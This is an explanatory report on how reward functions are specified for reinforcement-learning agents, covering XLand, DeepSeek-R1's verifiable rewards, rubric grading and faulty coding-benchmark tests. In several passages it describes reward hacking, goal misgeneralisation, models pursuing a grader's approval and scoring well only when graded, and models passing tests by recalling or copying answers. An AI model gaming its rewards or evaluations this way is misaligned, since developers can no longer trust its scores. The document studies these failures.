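# Where reward functions come from: who specifies the objective for agents that learn many skills

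## What a reward function is and why its source matters

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to increase its score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that rates what the agent does or the situations it reaches. These agents have beaten champions at Go, the team computer game Dota 2 and simulated motor racing, and people wrote the reward function in all three cases.

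An agent for a single game needs one reward function. A generalist agent, which can carry out many different tasks, including some it never trained on, needs either many reward functions or one that produces many skills. It isn't obvious who could write that many, or what the single one would be. The question matters because training improves whatever the reward function scores, whether or not the score matches what anybody wanted.

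### States, actions and totals

At each time step $t$, the world is in some state $s_t$. For a household robot, the state includes the positions of its arm, the furniture and everything on the floor. The agent picks an action $a_t$, the world moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number $r(s_t, a_t)$. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A real robot sees camera images and never the full state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore gives a general formulation in which the policy uses the whole history of the agent's observations and actions. A skill is a policy, or one setting of an adjustable policy, that produces a recognisable behaviour such as picking up a cup.

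Training aims at the total reward over time and not at the next point alone. The usual total is discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average $G$ an agent would collect by starting there and following $\pi$. The agent has to estimate this from experience, and its estimate is the value function. Many learning algorithms use the estimate as a baseline. If an action turns out better than the value function predicted, training makes that action more likely in similar situations.

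The reward function $r$ is the only part of this setup that specifies anything about cups or tidiness. Suppose we train the same robot three times with the same algorithm, in a room with three socks on the floor, a laundry basket by the door and a charging dock in the corner.

- With +1 for every sock that lands in the basket, the robot learns to fetch socks.
- With −1 for every second that its motors run, it learns to sit on the dock. The best possible total is zero, and sitting still achieves it.
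- With +1 for every patch of floor that its camera sees for the first time, it learns to tour the room and look behind the sofa. It rolls past the socks.

The sock rule lets the robot earn points repeatedly by taking the same sock out of the basket and dropping it in again. Suppose each drop takes five steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A robot that puts away three socks and stops collects about 2.7 points. A robot that keeps dropping the same sock forever collects about 19.4, so a good learning algorithm will find this loop if it explores enough. Subtracting a point for every sock that leaves the basket fixes this, but someone has to notice the problem first.

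Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent scores highly on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it with two functions, a true reward $r^*$ that captures what the designers care about and a proxy $\hat{r}$ that the agent trains on. Hacking happens when the agent does well by $\hat{r}$ and badly by $r^*$. A stricter definition, which the paper cites, counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies the wrong way round, so the sock rule was hackable even before the robot acted on it.

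### Can a reward express any goal?

Who writes a reward function matters only for goals that a reward function can express. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, claimed in 2004 that reward can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes this claim, known as the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of ..." maximizing the expected total of "a received scalar signal (reward)", where scalar means a single number.

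In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a reward function can express. In their thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function so that Bob, a learning agent, will perform it. Her function must be Markov, which means that it depends only on the current step and not on what came before. The paper proves that no such function exists for some tasks. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is Bob's position. Four policies count as success (always left, always right, always up, always down), and no Markov reward function gives those four a higher total reward than every other policy.

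A smaller example from Abel and colleagues shows why some tasks have no reward function. There are two states and two actions, and Bob should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, and in each state they take different actions. For both policies to be optimal, both actions must therefore be optimal in each state. But then an agent that takes the same action in both states collects just as much reward as the policies Alice wanted. Abel and colleagues also drew random tasks, 200 at a time, in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no reward function.

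The difficulty eases if the state records more of the past. For example, if the state included Bob's previous move, Alice could give him a point for repeating it. So the limit applies to rewards defined over a particular description of the world, and a designer can sometimes change that description.

Bowling and colleagues went after the exact conditions. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They then prove that a Markov reward function matching the preference exists, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

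- Completeness: for any two prospects, the preference ranks one above the other or counts them as equal. Someone who holds that justice and mercy cannot be compared violates it.
- Transitivity: there are no cycles.
- Independence: whoever prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same flip between banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a gamble on apple or chocolate exactly as good as the banana.
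- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that experience.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and yield a utility $u$ for whole histories. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference is new, and it allows the utility to be split into rewards for single steps: if $t$ is one step and $h$ the history that follows, then $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. In the two-state task, Bob should take the second action after the first, and the first after the second, so the earlier step reverses the preference over what follows. This violates the axiom, because a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 can shrink a preference but can't reverse it.

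Even ordinary goals can violate the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its operator wants the fastest service whose average energy use stays within a budget. The operator then prefers a slow plan within the budget to a fast plan that exceeds it. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each of these plans and the same very frugal third plan. If both gambles have average energy use within the budget, the operator prefers the one that includes the fast plan. The preference has changed because of an option common to both gambles, which independence forbids. A defender of the axiom could say that the operator should put a price on energy. But that is a demand on the operator, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rightly points out that a designer who writes a reward function should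 know what she gives up, including any values she regards as impossible to compare.

The hypothesis can be made true for a very large class of goals. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is one particular policy that always picks the same action in the same state, a reward of +1 for doing what that policy would do, and −1 for anything else, always works. This is not much help, because whoever writes that function already knows what to do in every state. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues has a milder version of the same limitation. They give an efficient algorithm that builds a reward function from a preference, but it needs that preference as input. Abel and colleagues quote an old complaint about how hard it is to put a number on "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork", and no axiom determines that number.

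### Programmed worlds come with a score

In *The Reward Problem*, a Google DeepMind workshop paper, Mathewson (2024) separates two questions that he thinks the field conflates. The "RL problem" is how an agent should maximise a given reward. The "reward problem" is how people turn loose ideas about good behaviour into a signal that an agent can maximise. He argues that researchers have spent a great deal of effort on maximising reward and far too little on specifying it.

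They could do this because they programmed the worlds in which their agents learned. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise, the agent slides a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and the reward is based on how long the pole stays up. The simulator's programmers wrote that rule into it. Nobody has programmed such a rule into the real world, so a robot gets no score from it for loading a dishwasher.

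Even in programmed worlds, designing the reward took more work than readers might guess from the results. In Go, the reward can be zero for every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but rule sets disagree about some rare final positions. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo on the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every game a computable score. The designers of OpenAI Five, the 2019 system for Dota 2, tried rewarding only wins and losses, but the agent learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off for a while partway through. For the main system, they added up many signals from the game, using weights that Dota experts chose at the start of the project and the team adjusted a handful of times.

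Abel and colleagues distinguish reward that defines the task, such as reward for the final win, from "bread crumbs" that guide the agent toward it, such as these extra signals. The agent receives both as a single number, so it cannot tell them apart. Sony AI's racing agent for the video game Gran Turismo earned reward for progress along the track and lost reward for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. It learned to stay behind opponents that were fast enough, because this earned plenty of progress reward without the risk of a collision. The team noticed and added a reward for passing. Mathewson rightly presents this as an example of successful reward design, but the fix depended on people who knew the purpose of a race and were watching the agent.

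Mathewson expects rewards to keep coming from humans. This seems slightly at odds with the paper's opening, which draws on Sutton's "bitter lesson" (that building human ideas into AI systems does not help in the long run) and calls on researchers to stop writing reward functions by hand. The two positions are consistent if judging behaviour is different from coding a reward function. He wants large collections of human judgements, such as rankings, demonstrations and descriptions of what an agent accomplished, and models that learn a reward from them. He also considers rewards that come from other agents, or from an outer process like evolution that compares candidate reward functions using a fitness function and keeps those whose agents score best. But he argues that humans would still decide whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or interesting.

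I think that reply is not enough to support the forecast. People may judge the finished agent without having supplied its training signal. Someone can also write a single formula for novelty and never look at most of the behaviours it rewards. "Rewards come from humans" could mean that a person wrote the rule, scored the behaviour, or only approved of the result, and these require very different amounts of human work.

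The robot that toured the room, an example of the novelty formula, had an intrinsic reward, which comes from the agent's own learning or experience rather than from success at a given task. In this case, the reward depended on whether the robot had seen a patch of floor before. The sock reward was extrinsic. Mathewson sees a trade-off between external reward and reward the agent computes itself. An external reward lets researchers compare several agents against the same standard. An internal reward gives up that comparison, but whoever builds the environment no longer has to build a reward into it, which is a considerable advantage in the real world.

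### Why a generalist makes it harder

Zhu writes the objective for a generalist agent as one policy that does well on average over environments $e$ and tasks $g$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t, a_t)\right]\right]$$

The outer average is over environments and tasks, and the inner one is over chance events within an attempt of $T$ steps. The reward function $r_g$, which is separate for every task, specifies everything the agent is meant to achieve. The paper takes these functions as given and notes in a footnote that designing them is an important engineering problem. That is reasonable for a paper about learning models of the world, but the problem it sets aside is most of what this report is about.

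A robot that does a thousand chores needs a thousand reward functions. If the racing example is typical, many of them will need several rounds of observation and repair, and there will be no function at all for a chore that nobody has thought of. A designer also can't count on a function written for one home working in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. The designer may therefore need to know where the robot will work before writing its reward function.

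The alternative is a single reward that leads to many skills. Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a generic reward could suffice for most abilities, but there is no agreement on what that reward should measure. A narrow reward, such as the sock reward, will produce grasping and steering, and perhaps door-opening if the socks are in another room, but it gives the robot no reason to learn to cook. A broader reward, such as the owner's satisfaction, would cover cooking too, but nobody knows how to compute it at every step.

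### What the agent ends up pursuing

Even with the right reward function, a trained agent may pursue something else. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but trained on levels where it always stood at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They had mostly learned to move right, although they missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

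Both goals had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor either one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found a simple remedy. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent went on to collect it wherever it was. This is encouraging, but the experimenters already knew which coincidence to break. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this failure, goal misgeneralisation, from goal misspecification, in which the stated goal itself is a poor proxy. In its example of misspecification, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

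The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues more generally in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is an event that changes the agent by strengthening the computations that led to it, though people tend to picture it as something the agent wants. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the robot's routines for spotting trash and carrying it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular motive to seize it, because it was never trained to act for the button's sake. Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward by saying that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, such as trash in the can. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim for it.

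The argument is a good corrective, but it applies more narrowly than its title suggests. Turner later limited it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the world. He also says that he had not analysed what changes when the agent starts out as a language model. That gap has become important because, on his account, the most direct way for an agent to end up pursuing reward is to already consider reward when making decisions, and a language model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) treats models that pursue a grader's approval as a practical concern. Such a model may behave well wherever it expects grading, and so score highly on safety evaluations, but nothing ties its behaviour to the developers'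 intentions when no grader is present. Developers can't tell from the reward function whether a given agent will learn to pursue the task, a coincidence like "move right", or the approval itself, so they have to test that agent.

Researchers have tried sources of reward ranging from people who write goals one at a time to formulas for novelty, code from language models, and drives modelled on the brain. The questions to ask about each are whose judgement sets the standard of success, what skills the training produced, and what went wrong, or would go wrong, if that standard were mistaken or removed.

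## Goals written by people: XLand and automated test suites

If people write the parts of goals once and let a program combine them, they can supply far more goals than they could write one at a time. DeepMind did this with XLand, a simulated 3D world in which up to three players move around, pick up objects and interfere with each other. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on hundreds of thousands of program-assembled games, then tested them on games they had never played.

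### How to build a goal

XLand goals are built from predicates, which are statements about the current state of the world that are either true (1) or false (0). Each predicate applies a relation, such as near, on, seeing or holding, to players, objects or floors, and can be negated. There are about 200 predicates. A goal consists of one or more options joined by "or", and each option consists of predicates joined by "and".

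One of the paper's examples uses four predicates:

- $\phi_1$: the agent is holding a purple sphere.
- $\phi_2$: the agent is near a yellow sphere.
- $\phi_3$: the agent sees an opponent.
- $\phi_4$: that opponent is not holding the yellow sphere.

The goal $g$ and its reward function are then

$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4), \qquad r_g(s) = \max\{\phi_1\phi_2,\ \phi_2\phi_3\phi_4\}$$

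A product of zeros and ones is 1 only when every factor is 1, so multiplication acts as a logical "and". If the agent stands empty-handed near the yellow sphere and sees an empty-handed opponent, the first product is 0 and the second is 1, so the agent earns 1 for that time step. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, $\phi_4$ becomes 0 and the reward stops. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so no agent can earn more than 900.

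The agent receives its goal together with its camera view but never sees its reward, so it has to judge from the picture whether the goal currently holds. Because the goal is an input, the team could give a trained agent a new goal without retraining it.

Each player has its own goal and can't see anyone else's. Hide and seek takes one predicate per player. The seeker has to see the opponent, and the hider has to stay out of the opponent's sight. With three options of three predicates each, the grammar yields more than $10^{18}$ different goals and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports training on roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, a tiny fraction of what was possible. Combined with different co-players, these made 3.4 million tasks. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, which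 would take more than 800 years at normal speed.

### Comparing agents when no single score fits

The best possible total reward varies a lot between games. A player who starts beside the object it has to be near can earn reward from the first step, while capturing a flag takes time. An average over all games would give too much weight to games with high totals and could hide complete failure on a small group of games. Using the worst score would be no better, because a few games are impossible and every agent scores zero on them.

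Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's score on each goal by an estimate of the best achievable score. The estimate came from playing the best mixture of the agents trained so far (a Nash equilibrium, in game theory terms) against the toughest co-players available. Because the estimate is based on existing agents, a better new agent can score above 100%.

They then sorted each agent's normalised scores across games from lowest to highest and took the score at every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if its score is at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more.

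Suppose a specialist gets a normalised score of 1.0 on four games out of ten and zero on the other six, while a second agent gets 0.3 on all ten. The specialist has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but its score is zero at every percentile up to the 50th, so the second agent ranks higher. If the specialist had scored 1.0 on six games, neither agent would rank above the other. The cut at the 50th percentile is the team's choice rather than a mathematical requirement, and it reflects their view that a generally capable agent should be competent at many things before it is excellent at a few.

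### Choosing the training games

Most games drawn at random are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn from. Before using a game, the training program had the agent play it ten times and had a control player, which acted at random, do the same. It accepted the game only under three conditions:

- The agent rarely reached a high score already.
- The agent usually beat the control player by some margin.
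- The control player did badly.

One of the paper's sample thresholds rejects any game in which the agent scores more than 450 points even once in ten plays. Another accepts a game only if the agent beats the control player by at least 2 points in all ten.

The thresholds changed during training. The team trained several agents side by side, and whenever one outranked another, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copied thresholds. From the third generation onward, it compared agents at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. People wrote the predicates and the ranking rule, and a search determined much of the rest. Without the selection of games, the score at the 10th percentile fell by about 65%.

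Even so, the plain goals were not enough at the start. An agent that can't see its reward risks losing that reward whenever it moves something, which discourages it from experimenting. For the first two generations, the team replaced the reward with $|r_t - r_{t-1}|$, which gives a point each time the goal switches from false to true or back. This deliberately encourages the same loop as the robot that keeps taking the same sock out of the basket, but it taught the agents to change things. After two generations, they earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks, but their normalised score at the 10th percentile was only 23%. The team then returned to the plain goals, and by the fifth generation the agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks, with normalised scores of 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median.

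### What the agents did on new games

The test set paired 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven different co-players. Humans also could not solve the few tasks in which the agents never received any reward, such as making an uncooperative opponent pick up an object. On this basis, the paper reports that its agent takes part in every solvable test task. This is a lenient standard, because an agent counts as taking part if it receives reward on just one of 900 steps.

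The 42 tasks that people wrote by hand are more informative. They included hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and the final agent averaged 585 points out of 900. On a selection of these tasks, the agent reached 39% of the maximum without practice and 77% after another 30 minutes of training. An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes reached 9%, so the earlier training helped with games outside the range it covered.

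In one hand-written task, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp. It had never faced this problem in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up. DeepMind cautions that such behaviours often look accidental, even though they occur consistently, so this isn't clear evidence of planning.

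Another task, called Stop Rolling, has a hand-written goal that is slightly wrong. A purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is not touching the red floor at the bottom and the agent is not holding it. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the game. Both agents satisfied the goal as written, but only the fifth-generation agent stopped the sphere from rolling.

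### The limits of the vocabulary

The agents learned many skills that no predicate mentions, such as building a ramp and stealing a sphere from an opponent, because these helped make a goal true in some game. But a skill that never helps an agent to be near, on, seeing or holding something brings no reward in XLand. An agent that carefully carries a cube to the blue floor gets the same reward as one that throws it there just as quickly.

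XLand goals also can't refer to the past, because every predicate describes the current state. No goal can require an agent to touch the red floor first and then the blue one. This is a practical case of the limit that Abel and colleagues proved for rewards that depend only on the current step. The number $10^{18}$ is misleading because it counts combinations of the same few relations, and more combinations of them would still not include a goal about order or care. The designers could add predicates for both only if they thought of them first.

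The training worlds also limited what the agents learned. In some hand-written tasks, a chasm separated the agents from their target, and they fell in and could not get out. Their training worlds had no inescapable pits, so they had never needed to avoid one. The agents also failed to lead a co-player onto a particular floor, even though it was programmed to follow them, but 30 minutes of extra training fixed this.

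DeepMind's next agent, AdA, is good evidence for the second limit. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a new version of XLand with the same goal language but richer physics. Designers wrote rules for how objects interact. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often could not see these rules and had to discover them over several attempts at each task, keeping its memory between attempts. After training on a pool of 25 billion tasks, AdA improved with practice about as fast as human players on 30 hand-written tasks, although the humans reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

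AdA learned to experiment because its designers built a world in which experiments were useful. It failed a task that humans solved, which required using one object to move another. The paper calls this situation extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had little chance to learn it, even with a pool of 25 billion tasks.

DeepMind has since built SIMA 2, an agent for several 3D virtual worlds, and uses its language model Gemini in the training, including to invent tasks. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, NYU professor Julian Togelius calls the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system for multiple games had not succeeded.

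### Answer keys for language models

People now do similar work for language models, writing answer keys, software tests and lists of requirements instead of predicates about spheres. A program that mechanically checks whether an output is correct is called a verifier, and training on its results is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method widely known and uses very simple rules. Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a language model that had only learned to predict text, and it saw no human-written solutions during this training. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

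- An accuracy reward for a correct result. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against a fixed set of test cases.
- A format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags, separate from the answer.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Training then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

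$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The baseline is the group's mean reward, so this method needs no value function. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The questions therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard, as in XLand.

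The training took 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and went through the question set 1.6 times, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. Nobody had to write solutions, but each question needed a reference answer or a set of tests. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write much longer answers, check its own steps and try alternative approaches. The rules did not directly reward these behaviours, which were useful for reaching a correct result, as the ramp was in XLand.

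The rules also did not measure readability, and R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. It was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its rewards did not cover. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek avoided using reward models (neural networks that predict a judge's preferences) for reasoning tasks because it found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Mechanical checks are harder to exploit, but they only work for tasks whose results can be checked mechanically. General requests have no answer key, so DeepSeek did use reward models for those, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

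### Rubrics for work without an answer key

A person can list what a web application should do, even though no single version is correct. A list like this, used to judge an output, is called a rubric. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used rubrics to train a language model that writes small interactive web applications. A typical requirement is that a panel opens after a click. People supplied the knowledge of what a good application does, and a language model helped them write the rubrics.

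An application earns nothing if its format or source code is invalid, and 0.1 if the code is valid but would fail when it runs. Otherwise, its reward is

$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the sum of the penalties for violated requirements, capped just below 1. More important requirements and more serious violations carry larger penalties. An application with penalties of 0.10 and 0.25, for instance, earns 0.72. The gates guarantee that an application that runs always earns more than one that doesn't, however many requirements it violates.

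The training raised the model's pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of such applications, by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%, a considerable gain on a task that no exact answer key could cover. The grader is a language model that reads the code and infers how the application would behave. People write the rubric and the grader applies it, so mistakes can come from either. A requirement missing from the rubric has no effect on the reward.

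In these two cases, the people who set the standard worked at, or supplied material to, companies that train language models. Open-source projects are another large source of standards for programming, since they already contain many tests that their maintainers wrote to check their own changes. A company can collect these tests at little cost, but the maintainers did not write them to grade a stranger's solution.

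### How often the tests are wrong

The best evidence on the quality of such tests comes from OpenAI's 2026 audits of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Both use their tests to evaluate finished models, not as training rewards. In each task, a model receives a software project and a description of a problem. It has to change the code, and it passes if its code passes hidden tests taken from the project's history.

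SWE-bench Verified contains the 500 problems that OpenAI kept after three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers later re-examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. These problems were chosen for their difficulty, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it still means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty.

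Just over a third of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the problem using a different function name fails. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. In one of these, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

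OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for. The model recalled that parameter from the project's later release notes in its written reasoning. Passing a faulty test may therefore be a sign that the model has seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder benchmark by the data company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). Some prompts left out necessary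 requirements or were misleading. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass.

Scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best models must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the solution may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

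These percentages don't apply to training rewards, since a developer may check its training tasks more or less carefully than a benchmark's tasks. The same kinds of fault do apply, because a reward for code also depends on tests. Their effects are worse in training, where a faulty test changes the model instead of just giving it the wrong score.

If all 16 answers in a group fix the problem but only one happens to use the function name the test requires, DeepSeek's formula gives that answer about +3.9 and the other 15 −0.26 each, leaving the format reward aside. Training then favours guessing what the tests require over solving the problem as described. A test that no answer can pass is less harmful, because all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. Tests that check too little are the most worrying, because they give full reward for unfinished work and no failure alerts the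 developers.

Careful human review of every test would be expensive. A set as large as DeepSeek's 208,000 questions would need over 600,000 reviews if three people checked each question, although many mathematical answers are much easier to check than software tests. OpenAI suggests that AI agents can take over part of the work, and its agents identified the same broad kinds of fault as the engineers. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%.

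## Rewards found by search: the hungry-thirsty experiment

XLand's designers wrote the goals and let a program search for games to train on. A program can also search for the reward function, as long as somebody supplies a way to compare the candidates. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took this idea from evolution. Animals are born with rewards for eating, drinking and exploring, probably because ancestors with these rewards left more offspring. The paper replaces the number of offspring with a fitness function that scores an agent's whole life.

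### The best reward for a given agent

A follow-up article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal reward function with a formula. With $e$ for the environment, it is

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, e\rangle}\left[F(h)\right]\right]$$

- $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and $A(r)$ is the same agent learning from reward function $r$.
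- $R_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions.
- $P$ is a probability distribution over environments, and $e \sim P$ is one environment drawn from it.
- $h$ is the history of one lifetime, meaning everything that the agent observes and does in $e$ while it learns.
- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history, a single number.
- $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $\arg\max$ picks the candidate with the highest one.

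To rate one candidate, the program draws an environment, lets an untrained agent learn in it from the candidate for one lifetime, and then computes the fitness. It repeats this in other environments and averages the results. The agent learns only from $r$, not from $F$. Fitness covers the whole lifetime, including the period before the agent has learned much, so a reward that speeds up learning scores higher than one that leads to the same behaviour later.

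The optimal reward can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly, because a reward based on fitness is always among the candidates. The definition doesn't specify how much better another reward can do, or what that reward looks like.

### Food, water and 3,240 candidates

The first experiment takes place on a 6-by-6 grid with four rooms separated by barriers with gaps in them. For each lifetime, the program randomly picks one corner that always has food and another that always has water. The agent can move in four directions, eat and drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step. After it drinks, its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each later step, so after about ten steps on average.

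The agent's fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking doesn't raise fitness directly and matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat.

Each agent lives for 75,000 steps. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates, for every action in every state, the discounted reward that will follow. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. A candidate reward function gives one number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of these functions, and this one won:

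| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The thirst penalty is the amount that a hungry agent loses by also being thirsty, which is $-0.01 - (-0.05) = 0.04$. The paper leaves the bottom row out of this calculation because the agent is almost always hungry. For the same reason, the surprisingly high reward for being thirsty after a meal probably means little.

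A reward based only on fitness must have the same value in both columns, so its thirst penalty is zero. Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward had a positive penalty, and fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so with this penalty it is worth roughly 0.4 points to a hungry agent, a little less than a meal. With other candidates, the agent spent far more time free of thirst, but it then ate too rarely.

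Fitness alone does worse because it gives the agent no immediate sign that drinking was useful. Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, from the meal across the grid to the water. This takes many trips, and some fail because thirst returns on the way. With the thirst penalty, the reward improves as soon as the agent drinks. Given enough time, Q-learning on fitness alone would also find the best route, but the agent misses meals while it learns.

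The simplest fitness-based rewards, which give a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because a reward of zero for being hungry doesn't push the agent to explore. The agent's value estimates start close to zero, so a small negative reward for being hungry soon makes every action that fails to bring food look worse than the untried ones, and the agent tries those instead.

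The winning reward encodes the fact that water helps, which is true in every environment. Each agent still has to learn where its own food and water are. This split between the reward and learning is useful for an agent that learns many skills, although here it produced only one, walking between two corners.

### A reward for playing with boxes

The second experiment in the paper replaces the food and water with two boxes in random corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat at once or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals eaten. The 54,000 candidate rewards can depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes.

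In one version, the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent cannot gain fitness during that time. The best reward function still favored opening boxes. A hungry agent got −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. After eating, it got 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was.

Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes that held no food. When food appeared, they already knew how to open the boxes, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening a box leads to food. These agents also tended to wait beside one box, while the first group ran back and forth and ate from both.

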